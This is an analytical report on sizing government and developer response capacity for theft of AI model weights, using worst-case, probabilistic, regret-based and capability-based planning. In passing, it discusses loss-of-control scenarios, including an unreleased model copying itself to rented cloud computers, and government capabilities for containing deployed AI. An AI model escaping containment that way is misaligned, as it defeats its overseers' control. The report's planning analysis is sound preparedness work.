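A "maximum of maximums" makes most sense for hazards that have something like a maximum. Forecasters can simulate thousands of hurricanes hitting the same stretch of coast and record the highest water level at each point. The result is uncertain, but forecasters who use the same model and storms will get the same result.

Weight theft has no such limit. A scenario that ends with a state secretly holding a copy requires 60 responders, and one that continues to public release requires 200. Doubling the number of organisations that need help raises the total to 320. A planner could also add simultaneous thefts from six developers, or a theft during a pandemic. All of these are conceivable, so the size of the response depends on where the planner chooses to stop.

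The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* uses a reasonable worst case, which leaves out highly unlikely variations to keep planning proportionate. This would probably exclude the theft during a pandemic. But someone has to judge which variations are highly unlikely, so planners still need the probabilities they hoped to avoid. Suppose experts put the chance of a public release at 1% a year. A planner who ignores anything below 2% would keep 60 people available, while a cutoff of 0.5% would require 200.

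Engineers set a more explicit limit by choosing a "design event". They build the structure to withstand that event and plan separately for anything worse. A town might build its flood wall for a flood with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one flood of that size or larger is about 26%, so the town also needs warnings and evacuation routes in case water comes over the wall.

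Planning for events worse than the design event matters as much as the design event itself. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high overwhelmed defences designed for about six, and flooded most of the backup generators. US regulators then ordered nuclear plants to prepare for events beyond their design basis, and operators bought portable pumps and generators that they could use whatever had caused the failure.

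An agency could do the same for weight theft. It could plan for a state secretly obtaining the weights as its design event, keep 60 trained people available, and write a separate plan for a public release of the weights that names who would phone the hospitals and what other work would stop. This is more honest than calling either number "the worst case", because the agency acknowledges that 60 people will sometimes be too few.

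Unlike the town, which can estimate its 1% flood from river records, an agency has no series of past thefts from which to calculate a 1% theft. Its choice of design event would be a decision about how large a shortfall to accept, and ministers should make that decision openly instead of presenting it as a technical finding.

### Influenza planning before COVID-19

Planning for a large enough worst case can still leave a country without the capabilities it needs. Before COVID-19, the UK's risk assessments contained only two reasonable worst cases for human infectious disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry compares the two, and their 2019 versions differed enormously.

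| Assumption in 2019 | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Casualties, not counting deaths | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Effect of the response | None included | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

The influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the other one, which officials had modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus, like SARS, but spread on the scale of an influenza pandemic. It killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, far fewer than the influenza scenario allowed for. The comparison is imperfect because that scenario included no countermeasures, but underestimating the possible deaths was clearly not the UK's main problem.

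Neither scenario gave officials a reason to build a system that could test millions of people and trace their contacts. The influenza scenario treated mass illness as inevitable, so planners concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. The smaller scenario included contact tracing, but only for an outbreak of about 2,000 cases. The Inquiry found that officials had not properly considered the technology, skills and infrastructure needed for testing and tracing on a mass scale.

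They had also not assessed the side effects of a lockdown. In April 2022, a government board called this a significant gap and noted that lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

Another surprise was that people without symptoms could spread the disease. In *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, Shostack and Dykstra (2024) cite this as an event that violated planners' assumptions, because planners had expected to screen travellers for signs such as fever or a cough. They suggest that the failure of a major encryption method could be a cybersecurity equivalent. Adding another 100,000 deaths to the influenza scenario would not have revealed the mistaken assumption about symptoms.

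The same mismatch appears in the three-case example. If a government hired exactly the 200 people needed for a public release and a state secretly took a copy instead, it would have 15 too few people to identify the thief, even though that case needs only 60 responders in total. Of the 120 people hired to help hospitals and other organisations, 110 would have nothing to do.

A plan that starts after the weights are public could also repeat the mistake of treating the harm as inevitable. If engineers interrupt the copying in time, the response needs 20 people instead of 200. The plan might spend heavily on the 200 responders and nothing on helping engineers stop the copying sooner.

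### Was influenza still a reasonable choice?

The case for the influenza plan was serious. Experts throughout the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale health threat, and the Inquiry agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's risk assessment unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that officials could not reasonably plan for everything. They used good risk assessments to identify capabilities, which they would then adapt quickly when something happened. She said the unit did not realistically have the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios.

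Her point about staff time is fair, but the work of planning for one more scenario would have been small compared with the harm of a pandemic. The Inquiry points out that SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had already made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. It recommends using a range of scenarios for each risk instead of a single worst case.

In its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agrees that planners should not rely on a single scenario, and says that its guidance already requires departments to generate several. But it still considers a plausible, challenging worst case the right benchmark for generic capabilities, which responders can use in any kind of emergency.

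That is a good argument for worst-case planning of staff such as call handlers and press officers, who do similar work in a flood and a cyberattack. It is much weaker for specialists, because an agency cannot turn a hospital adviser into an intelligence analyst in the first week of a theft. Similarly, after a hurricane, the US could not use all of its capabilities because they were weighted towards terrorism.

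British planning has broadened since the pandemic. The Cabinet Office says its approach now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) includes a pandemic caused by an unknown "disease X". It assumes that half the population falls ill, but says the real share could be higher or lower. In a July 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) described early work on a pilot to assess the country's capabilities against a wider range of scenarios. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how its main risk assessment should handle multiple scenarios and plans to make changes from 2027.

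A worst case can mislead people during an emergency as well as before it. Lord Sedwill, the former head of the civil service, told the Inquiry that the government acted slowly early in the COVID-19 outbreak, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. He thought it focused too much on the chance of the reasonable worst case and too little on what was likely to happen.

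Responders to a weight theft could have similar trouble. Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, found that a major cyber incident can be hard to tell from an ordinary one at first, which makes it difficult to judge how large the early response should be. On the first night, a duty officer may know only that an unusually large file has left a server, and a plan for 200 people is little help in deciding whether to call five of them or 50.

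### What the extra responders cost

Preparing for an emergency costs money even if the emergency never happens, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* acknowledges. The Center for a New American Security estimates a cost of $342,000 a year per employee, so 60 full-time responders would cost about $20.5 million a year and 200 would cost $68.4 million. The difference of almost $48 million is nearly five times the budget of the US model-testing centre. A government could use that money to test more models or to help developers prevent thefts.

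A shortage of suitable people could also limit capacity before money does. Holding 200 responders instead of 60 would require 140 more people, which is more than even the higher rough estimate of the staff handling the UK's ordinary cyber caseload.

Defenders of worst-case planning can reply that these people need not sit idle. According to the 2026 guide, the UK prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, using resources such as national stockpiles and expert teams. Someone trained to help a hospital after a model theft could spend most of the year helping hospitals after ordinary ransomware attacks. The government also doesn't have to employ everyone. FEMA's targets count capacity across the whole country, and Fugate wants emergency managers to build a team that includes the wider community.

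Sharing responders greatly reduces the cost but makes them less dependable. If criminals used a stolen model to attack many companies at once, ordinary incidents would increase just as the theft response needed the same people. An agency that counts shared staff towards its 200 should therefore check how many could leave their usual work during such a surge.

### What probabilities would add

With probabilities, a planner can weigh the cost of responders who turn out not to be needed against the harm of having too few. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come.

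Let the cost of holding one responder for a year be 1, and the cost of lacking one during an incident be p. If an agency already has x responders, one more costs 1 whatever happens and saves p only if the demand, D, is greater than x. The extra person is worth holding when

p × P(D > x) > 1

The agency should hold the smallest capacity that covers demand with a probability of at least 1 − 1/p.

In an invented example with at most one theft a year, the annual probability is 0.90 for no theft, 0.05 for interrupted copying, 0.04 for secret possession by a state, and 0.01 for public release. Holding no responders is then enough with probability 0.90. Holding 20 raises that probability to 0.95, holding 60 raises it to 0.99, and holding 200 covers every case.

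| Cost of lacking a responder (p) | Required probability of covering demand | Responders to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.933 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 60 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 200 |

With these probabilities, holding 200 responders is worth the cost only if being one responder short costs more than 100 times as much as holding one. A planner who insists on 200 to cover the worst case is therefore assuming that the ratio is at least that high, or that a public release is more likely than 1%.

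Planners can also check whether a value of p is believable. At $342,000 per responder, a p of 50 means that each missing responder leads to about $17.1 million of harm. In the public-release case, one responder helps 20 organisations in five days, so that help would have to prevent an average of $855,000 of harm at each. Hospitals and insurers could at least say whether that sounds reasonable.

The probabilities are harder to check, and the required capacity is sensitive to them. Suppose p stays at 50 and the total chance of theft stays at 10%, but the chance of state possession falls from 4% to 2% and the chance of public release rises from 1% to 3%. Sixty responders then have a 97% chance of covering demand, which is below the required 98%, so the required capacity jumps to 200. Without any confirmed cases, no expert could reliably tell a 1% chance of public release from a 3% chance.

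With the original probabilities, the expected cost of staffing and shortages is 130 for 60 responders and 200 for 200 responders. With the revised probabilities, it is 270 for 60 responders and still 200 for 200. Holding 200 in the first case or 60 in the second therefore adds 70 to the expected cost, the same as keeping 70 more people for a year.

The overall rate of theft causes the same problem. The two conventional estimates from the public record, 0.02 and 0.04 thefts per developer per year, imply that six developers together have about an 11% or 21% chance of at least one theft a year. If one theft in ten were a public release, as in the original probabilities, the chance of a public release would be 1.1% or 2.1%. At a p of 50, the lower chance gives 60 responders and the higher gives 200, so the choice of statistical convention could change the number of people a government hires by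 140.

The formula also assigns the same loss to every missing responder. In practice, the few engineers who can stop the copying probably matter far more than the last few people phoning hospitals. A planner could give each task its own value of p, but would then have to justify more numbers.

Probabilities are still useful because they show where two planners disagree. When p is 50, the choice between 60 and 200 depends on whether the chance of public release is above or below 2%. Present evidence can't show which it is, so it can't determine the size of the response.

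### Finding a gap and deciding how much to buy

Planners can use a worst case to identify missing capabilities without using it to decide how much of each to hold. In a pilot study, for example, Mengesha and colleagues started with the government capabilities needed for AI scenarios that threaten human existence, then removed those already needed for global catastrophes. This left one family of capabilities, for containing computing power, models, deployments and infrastructure.

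The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and only seven scenarios were in the most severe class, so Mengesha and colleagues treat the result as an illustration. Planners can still reasonably get this kind of result from a worst case. A government could check whether it has the legal authority and technical means to do each thing on that short list. The study leaves for later work the question of how much capacity governments hold.

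For some capabilities, most of the planning work is finding the gap. A law that lets an agency order cloud providers to suspend a customer takes about as much work to write for ten providers as for 100. In the three-case example, only a public release requires responders to have copies removed, and at a p of 50 the original probabilities would justify no permanent staff for it. The government might still want the law, because it could not pass one within the earlier 12-hour target for suspending access.

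Help for hospitals is different, because its cost rises with every person hired. Imagining a public release shows that somebody has to provide this help, but whether the government should pay for ten people or 120 depends on how many organisations would need them, how long those organisations could wait, and what else these people could be doing.

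## What do planning methods that need no probabilities add?

Planners who cannot estimate the chance of a theft can still test each plan against many possible futures and note where it fails. Two methods from RAND, capability-based planning and robust decision making, work this way. They are good for choosing a mix of skills and finding the assumptions a plan depends on. They help much less in deciding how many people are needed, which still depends on how severe a future planners include or how large a shortfall they will accept.

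### Capability-based planning

Davis (2002), in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, defines capability-based planning as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. He was writing for the US Department of Defense, which for nearly four decades had sized its forces against one or two detailed scenarios. Davis calls this a trick, which worked because the Soviet Union was such a large and varied threat that forces built to face it could do most other things too. It stopped working in the 1990s, when planners substituted simultaneous wars with Iraq and North Korea.

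A scenario can be severe in one respect and easy in another. Assembling a huge army usually gives the other side some warning, so planners who prepare for the largest army may never test how their forces would handle a surprise attack. Using the public release of stolen weights as the worst case creates a similar problem. It requires the most responders, but everyone learns of it at once, so a plan built around it doesn't test whether anyone would notice a secret theft.

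Davis still wants planners to study specific threats. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) agrees and blames single scenarios more than the use of threats.

Under his method, planners first list many scenarios by name, then vary the details within each one, such as the warning time, the enemy's strategy and the quality of allies. They test every option across these variations to find the conditions in which it succeeds, struggles or fails, instead of giving it a single score.

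One of his examples is stopping an invading army within 100 km. He varies the army's speed, the number of vehicles the defenders must destroy, the delay before they can get past its air defences, the number of aircraft and other shooters, and how many vehicles each one destroys per day. The defenders stop the army in time only when several of these factors are favourable together. If the army moves at 35 km a day and its air defences hold for five days, it covers 175 km before the first attack, so the defenders fail however many aircraft they have.

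The same kind of test would be useful for weight theft. If a thief needs 12 hours to copy the weights and permission to disconnect the server takes 24, a planner who varied only the number of engineers would miss the problem.

Davis largely leaves the question of how much capability to buy outside his study, but he gives an example of how the department has answered it. The department keeps enough capability to drop a brigade by parachute, but not a whole division, because the larger capability would be expensive and planners struggled to find circumstances in which a larger drop would make sense. An agency could apply the same reasoning to hospital advisers by listing the situations in which 120 would help and 40 would not. This check is sensible, but it relies on judgement about which situations to list.

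Davis also suggests comparing options by effectiveness per dollar. In his invented scores, a $2 billion package of communications and surveillance systems is slightly more effective than a $250 million standing headquarters. The headquarters ranks far higher once cost is included, and he expects it to stay near the top even if many of the assumptions change.

Davis is wary of sizing forces from the probabilities of different wars, since a war may be unlikely because the US has the forces to deter it. This objection is weaker for theft of model weights. Responders cannot take back a stolen copy, so they probably do little to deter a state with its own data centres, although they might discourage a thief who has to rent computers. Planners who use Davis's method do not need the probability of a theft, but they still have to judge how likely their response is to work. Davis writes that discussing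 whether a mission will succeed "necessarily involves probabilistic considerations".

### Robust decision making

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) turns this kind of testing into a computer search. Analysts generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one possible future with one strategy. They look for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most futures, then use the computer to find the futures in which it does badly. They can then improve the strategy or accept the weakness.

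To compare strategies, they use regret, which is the gap between what a strategy achieves and what the best available strategy would have achieved in the same future:

Regret(strategy, future) = best performance possible in that future − performance of the strategy in that future

A strategy has low regret in a terrible future if no other strategy would have done much better. This makes regret a fairer test of a response plan than total harm, because responders can do little about a well-hidden copy under any plan.

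Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and pollution over the 21st century. A strategy with fixed pollution targets did badly in futures where growth was fast and cutting pollution was expensive. A strategy called Safety Valve set similar targets but relaxed them if the cost exceeded 1% of a region's economic output. It did better, with high regret in only 51 of 2,278 sampled futures.

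They then calculated that policymakers should prefer a different strategy only if each of those 51 futures were at least nearly ten times as likely as any other future. At exactly ten times, the 51 futures together would have a probability of about 19%, compared with about 2% if all the futures were equally likely. Policymakers could disagree about dozens of other probabilities and still choose Safety Valve, as long as they agreed that 19% was too high for those 51 futures.

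The three-case example is small enough to test by hand. Suppose responders cannot switch tasks, and an agency considers a team acceptable if every task has at least half the people it needs. The table compares the teams designed for each case with a fourth team. For each task, the fourth team has half the people required in the case that needs the most for that task.

| Team | Interrupted copying | Undisclosed possession by a state | Public release |
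|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, designed for interrupted copying | Acceptable | Fails: 2 of the 20 people needed to identify the thief | Fails: nobody to remove copies |
| 60 people, designed for state possession | Acceptable | Acceptable | Fails: nobody to remove copies |
| 200 people, designed for public release | Acceptable | Fails: 5 of the 20 people needed to identify the thief | Acceptable |
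| 109 people, spread across all tasks | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The team of 109 has eight people to investigate, ten to identify the thief, eight for legal and public questions, eight to assess the model, 15 to remove copies and 60 to help organisations at risk. It passes in all three cases, while the team of 200 fails in one, so comparing only the totals would mislead a planner about which team is safer.

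The next step is to look for futures in which the team of 109 fails. Its 60 advisers can provide half the help needed as long as there are no more than 480 organisations for each day of the deadline. With a five-day deadline, the limit is 2,400 organisations, exactly the number in the example, so a slightly larger release would make the team unacceptable. The number of organisations and the deadline are therefore the first two assumptions for the agency to check.

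The total of 109 depends on the agency's choice to require half the people. If it required three-quarters, it would need 164. Half the usual staff might also achieve much less than half the usual result, particularly when only a few engineers know how to stop the copying. The test is therefore a better guide to the balance of the team than to its size.

### A pilot study of AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues apply these ideas to AI emergencies. They wanted their scenarios to be as varied as possible, whether or not each one was likely. They chose four classes of threat and varied three conditions, or axes, in each. Each axis had two possible values, which gave eight combinations per class. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, they preferred the more severe ones.

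| Class of threat | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Few or many people have access to the AI capability | The harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Somebody does or does not intend the outcome | The actor does or does not have authority to use the AI this way | A human approves the decisive action, or the AI acts alone |
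| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised | Few or many have access |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended | Few or many have access | Human approval or AI acting alone |

They describe each government capability as a function applied to a target. For example, applying the function "contain" to the target "deployment" gives the capability of containing a deployed AI system. They identified 65 capabilities and rated 13 of them against the scenarios.

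| Rating | What the rater decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | Three levels |
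| Externalities | How much harm would using it cause? | Three levels |

Timing affects the answers, because a government may be able to contain a system on the first day but not in the second week. The raters therefore judged each capability from the earliest moment when all three of these were true: the need existed, a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act, and the action could reach its target. They also recorded their reasons before scoring.

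A government can then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the conditions.

| Decision rule | Conditions a capability must meet in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It applies, is at least partly effective and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It has the highest level of effectiveness and does no severe harm |
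| Do no harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, counting only threats to human existence |

Mengesha and colleagues also call the load-bearing rule "minimax", but it is unrelated to minimax regret, which is a rule for choosing a quantity.

### What the pilot found

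Coordination capabilities ranked highest under most of the rules. The top two were mobilising institutions and taking joint action with other countries. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start work on coordination before it agrees on a strategy. It could name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check its contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators.

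That advice is reasonable for weight theft as well, because it costs little and the Hugging Face investigation depended on two companies comparing evidence. But coordination alone rarely decides the outcome. When only decisive effects counted, the score for mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, while containing a deployed system scored highest, at 0.32. A government that only improved its contact lists would have the most widely useful capability but might still be unable to shut down a deployed system.

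The ratings also suggest that governments cannot improvise most of what they would need. For 12 of the 13 capabilities, preparation was usually necessary. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could use without preparation was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. Much of the difference is presumably due to agencies that already handle biological and cyber threats. After a theft of model weights, the same agencies might help with the investigation, but less with finding and removing copies of the model.

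Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of these capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". If so, spending on only 11 of the 12 could be wasted, which would be a strong reason to fund all 12 together.

That conclusion seems too strong for weight theft. If stolen weights were released publicly, a government with nobody to remove copies could still warn hospitals, which would prevent some harm. The number 12 also depends on how strictly the raters interpreted "necessary". At the other extreme, they found no indispensable capability in the scenario "Winning the AGI Race", and they suggest that either their list is incomplete or emergency response is the wrong remedy.

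All these results are illustrative. Members of the research team did the ratings themselves, and no capability received more than two ratings. Time was the obstacle, because rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments for each complete set, and a reliable result would need several sets from outside experts. The team also tried using language models as raters, but says that researchers must first check such ratings against expert judgement.

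The number of scenarios is unclear. Four classes with eight combinations each should give 32, but the paper's discussion of limitations gives 28 and one chart gives 29, with no explanation. The published scores fit 28 best, since one out of 28 rounds to 0.04 and nine out of 28 to 0.32. If that is right, containing a deployed system was decisive in nine scenarios and mobilising institutions in one. With counts this small, moving one or two scenarios would noticeably change the scores.

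Even a complete set of ratings would rank priorities without giving quantities. The method could put containment ahead of public warnings without indicating whether containment needs six people or 60. It also assumes a generally competent government and doesn't specify when to start building a capability.

Weight theft is not one of the four classes. The paper gives the axes but no full list of scenarios, so it is unclear whether the cyberattacks include a theft. The closest example, in the introduction, is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. The cyber axes would separate secret possession by a state, where few people have access, from public release, where many do. But interrupted copying has no natural place on them because nobody gains access to a working model.

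Scenarios designed for theft could instead vary whether the stolen copy is complete, whether the holder shares it, and whether the holder owns enough computers to run it. The last factor would show whether cutting off rented computers could help.

### Minimax regret

Planners can use minimax regret to choose a number of responders without estimating probabilities. For each number, they find the future in which it would perform worst compared with the best choice for that future. They then choose the number for which this gap, called the maximum regret, is smallest.

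As in the earlier calculation, holding one responder for a year costs 1 and lacking one during an incident costs p, here set at 5. With hindsight, the cheapest choice is to hold exactly as many people as the year requires. Compared with that choice, each unnecessary responder adds a regret of 1, and each missing responder adds 4 because the agency loses 5 but saves the 1 it would have spent.

| Responders held | Regret with no theft (0 needed) | Interrupted copying (20 needed) | State possession (60 needed) | Public release (200 needed) | Largest regret |
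|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 240 | 800 | 800 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 160 | 720 | 720 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 560 | 560 |
| 160 | 160 | 140 | 100 | 160 | **160** |
| 200 | 200 | 180 | 140 | 0 | 200 |

The best choice is 160 people, where the regret from a year with no theft equals the regret from a public release. Having more people would increase the regret from a year with no theft, and having fewer would increase the regret from a public release.

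The general formula follows from the same balance. Let D now be the largest possible demand, and k the number held. The largest regret from holding too many is k, which occurs when nobody is needed. The largest regret from holding too few is (p − 1)(D − k), which occurs when demand is D. Setting them equal gives

k = (p − 1)(D − k), so k = D(p − 1)/p

With p = 5, the agency should hold 80% of the responders needed in the worst case, which is 160 people if that case needs 200 and 320 if it needs 400. At the earlier estimate of $342,000 per responder, the larger team would cost about $54.7 million more a year.

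| Largest possible demand (D) | p = 5 | p = 15 | p = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 56 | 59 |
| 200 | 160 | 187 | 196 |
| 400 | 320 | 373 | 392 |

The rule needs no probabilities, but it still depends on the chosen worst case. Multiplying the cost of a shortage by ten, from 5 to 50, raises the recommended team from 160 to 196 people, while doubling the worst case doubles the team. The interrupted and state cases have no effect because only the two extremes matter. An official who wants a larger team could get 80 more people by persuading colleagues to add 100 to the worst case.

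Minimax regret also gives a very different answer from the earlier calculation with probabilities, which favoured having no responders at a p of 5. With those probabilities, staffing and shortages would cost an average of 27 a year with no responders and 162 a year with 160 responders. If the invented probabilities were roughly right, the agency would pay six times as much to avoid looking badly wrong in an unlikely year.

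That could still be reasonable if officials have no idea how likely a theft is and could not tolerate a very large shortfall. But Lempert and colleagues, who borrow the idea of regret from the statistician L. J. Savage, point out that participants can manipulate his rule and that it can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. They look for strategies with small regret across many futures instead of judging each only by its worst result.

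The best choice also depends on how planners measure regret. Lempert and colleagues describe relative regret, which divides ordinary regret by the best result possible in that future. A loss of $100 therefore counts for more when the best strategy would have earned $200 than when it would have earned $1 million. Suppose planners consider only years with an incident, so demand is between 20 and 200, and divide each regret by the lowest possible cost for that level of demand. The best choice is then about 71 responders, compared with 164 under ordinary regret. Both calculations assume the same theft, and neither uses probabilities.

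### Equal treatment hides a set of weights

Critics can fairly object that planners who leave out probabilities may be using them without saying so. For example, when p is 5, minimax regret selects 160 people, which would also have the lowest average cost if every level of demand from 0 to 200 were equally likely. An agency that hires 160 people is therefore behaving as if it had a 70% chance each year of needing more than 60, an estimate few officials would defend.

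Counting scenarios has a similar effect. Suppose a capability is necessary in all eight loss-of-control scenarios and nowhere else. With four classes of eight scenarios each, its score is 0.25. If the researchers split cyberattacks into two classes of eight, there would be 40 scenarios and the score would fall to 0.20, even though loss of control would be no less likely or harmful.

Mengesha and colleagues accept this objection. They call the absence of weights "a stance and not neutrality" and acknowledge that the selection of scenarios becomes the weighting. They reply that explicit weights would bring back the predictions they are trying to avoid, and that declaring the axes in advance at least makes the bias visible. They also compared their scenarios with five possible worlds for 2030 from the UK's Government Office for Science. Every scenario could occur in at least two of these worlds,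 but apparently only 14% of the scenarios fit the one called "Slow Burn".

This is a good defence against the charge of concealment, since anyone can inspect the axes and propose others, but it is a less persuasive reason to leave the weights unchanged. A planner who expects AI to advance slowly would be using a ranking based mostly on futures they consider unlikely. The researchers also preferred the more severe scenario in each combination, which pushes the ranking further in one direction.

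Lempert and colleagues offer a better answer by calculating how far the weights would have to change before the decision changed. Their calculation still has hidden weights, because it treats the 51 bad futures as being as likely as each other, and does the same for the rest. They note that analysts could repeat it with other assumptions.

The same check works on the pilot study. If containing a deployed system was decisive in nine of 28 scenarios and mobilising institutions in one, that one scenario would have to be more than nine times as likely as each of the others for mobilising institutions to rank higher. Their order therefore depends fairly little on the scenario weights, though it could change if other experts gave different ratings.

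The team of 109 does less well on this check. Compared with the team of 60 designed for state possession, it has 59 fewer vacancies in a public release, but 18 more in the state case and four more if the developer interrupts the copying. With a p of 50 and the earlier chances of 5% for interrupted copying and 4% for state possession, it is cheaper only if the annual chance of public release is above about 3.2%, and the original example put that chance at 1%. An agency could still prefer the team that is acceptable in every case, but it should say either that it is paying extra for this or that it thinks the chance of public release is above 3.2%.

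## How should capacity be divided between permanent staff, surge and shared reserves?

A developer needs its own permanent staff for the first hours of a theft, when only people who know its systems can do much. It can hire most other responders when needed or share them with other firms. Sharing saves a lot of money as long as incidents happen at one firm at a time, but a flaw that affects several firms at once can overwhelm a shared team.

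### From people on the payroll to people on duty

An agency that employs 20 responders has far fewer at work at three in the morning. A week has 168 hours. Someone on a 40-hour week who spends 39 days a year on leave, sickness and training works an average of 34 hours a week. Staffing one post around the clock therefore takes

168 ÷ 34 ≈ 4.9

or about five employees. If the agency spread its 20 responders evenly, four would be on duty at any hour.

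Meeting the earlier target of ten shutdown orders in six hours requires 12 people. Keeping 12 people on duty around the clock would take about 60 employees and cost $20.5 million a year, at the Center for a New American Security's estimate of $342,000 per employee. It would be cheaper to staff one post continuously, for about $1.7 million a year, and have the other 11 people on call at home. The person on duty would need the authority to disconnect a server, because a thief could finish copying the weights before the others were ready to respond.

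In an emergency, two people on 12-hour shifts can cover a post around the clock for a week, but at 84 hours each they will soon start making mistakes. That may be acceptable when a theft is interrupted and the response ends within days, but it won't work when a state secretly holds the weights and the response lasts a year. Most of the 60 people in the year-long response could work ordinary days, but if all 60 posts ran around the clock, the agency would need about 300 employees.

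### Why a team sized for the average falls behind

A team that can handle two incidents a week will fall behind if two arrive each week on average, because it cannot carry unused capacity from quiet weeks into busy ones.

| Week | New incidents | Backlog if the team handles two a week | Backlog if it handles three a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
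| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Queueing theory gives a general rule. If one team takes cases one at a time, cases arrive at random and their lengths vary widely, then

average wait = average time per case × ρ/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the time that the team is busy. If a case takes a day on average, the wait is one day for a team that is busy half the time, four days at 80% and nine days at 90%. At 100% the queue grows without limit. Clustered incidents make the waits longer still.

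The earlier estimate that the UK's ordinary caseload might occupy 39 people is an average, so a team of exactly 39 would fall behind. A theft of model weights would go to the front of the queue, and a hospital hit by ransomware might have to wait.

Average demand can also change. *The Union Civil Protection Mechanism's rescEU reserve* (European Court of Auditors, 2026) examines a shared European stock of disaster equipment and supplies. It reports that countries activated the wider disaster-response system about four times as often in 2020–2024 as in the previous five years, so a reserve sized for the earlier average would have been much too small.

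### Five sources of responders

Besides permanent staff, an organisation can reassign people from other work or pay a private firm a retainer, a regular fee for the right to call on its teams. It can also train reservists, who have other jobs and serve when called, or sign a mutual aid agreement, under which organisations lend each other staff. The comparisons below are based on judgement rather than measurement.

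| Source | Time to start | Cost in a quiet year | Clearance and access | Knowledge of the developer's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Minutes to hours | Full salaries | Already in place | High at the developer, low at an agency |
| Reassigned staff | Hours to weeks | Little, apart from training | Company access, but often no government clearance | Often good, though they may lack investigative skills |
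| Private retainer | Hours to days | Annual fee | The client can check people in advance | Low unless they have practised there |
| Reservists | Days | Training and some pay | The agency has to keep clearances current | Depends on their usual job |
| Mutual aid | Hours to days, if the lender can spare anyone | Joint exercises | Each organisation has its own rules | Low, and a rival may not be welcome |

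Anthropic's reassignment of staff in August 2026 is evidence that a developer can redirect many engineers when it decides to. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, more than twice the 60 responders in the state case. But that figure combines three kinds of work, and reassigning people is different from calling them in overnight, so it doesn't show that 150 people could start tracing a thief the next day.

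Newcomers also take up the time of the few people who understand the problem. If 30 reassigned engineers each need two hours of individual instruction from one of five experts, each expert loses 12 hours. A developer could avoid much of this by choosing the engineers in advance, training them for a few days a year and arranging their access to the logs.

### A proposal for a US government retainer

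In *Cybersecurity on Retainer*, Pasternak and Gaiser propose that the US government pay private security firms each year to keep investigation and response teams ready for severe cyber incidents. The teams would train with government responders and could deploy for months or years. The government would decide which organisations they helped first.

The main argument is that the government cannot hire enough specialists itself. The 2021 budget gave CISA 181 positions in threat hunting, which includes incident response, and not all of those staff could respond to incidents. A 2022 report found that CISA took an average of 198 days to bring in a new employee after making an offer, so someone offered a job on the day of a theft would typically start more than six months later.

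The model for a cyber retainer is the Maritime Security Program, which pays shipping companies to make 60 vessels available in wartime. In 2022 it paid $5.3 million per ship, or $318 million in total. Pasternak and Gaiser expect a cyber retainer to cost a fraction of that because it would not have to maintain ships, but they leave the number of teams and the price for later work.

They think a retainer would work better than a civilian reserve or the Defense Production Act. A 2021 bill would have let CISA test a reserve of up to 30 people, but they consider that too small, and CISA's busy technical staff would have little time to get to know the reservists. The Defense Production Act could make security firms put government work first. They would keep it as a backup, because officials would first have to find suitable firms and work out how to coordinate them. Some of the act's key authorities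 have now expired, which makes it a weaker backup.

Pasternak and Gaiser object to reservists partly because they would leave private response teams just when those teams were busiest. Their own proposal has the same problem, since a retained team would have to leave its other clients unless the fee had paid for extra staff. They hope the proposal would encourage firms to expand, but they describe its main aim as making existing capacity available to the organisations that matter most for national security. That aim is worthwhile, but retaining 60 responders would not add 60 people to the total workforce.

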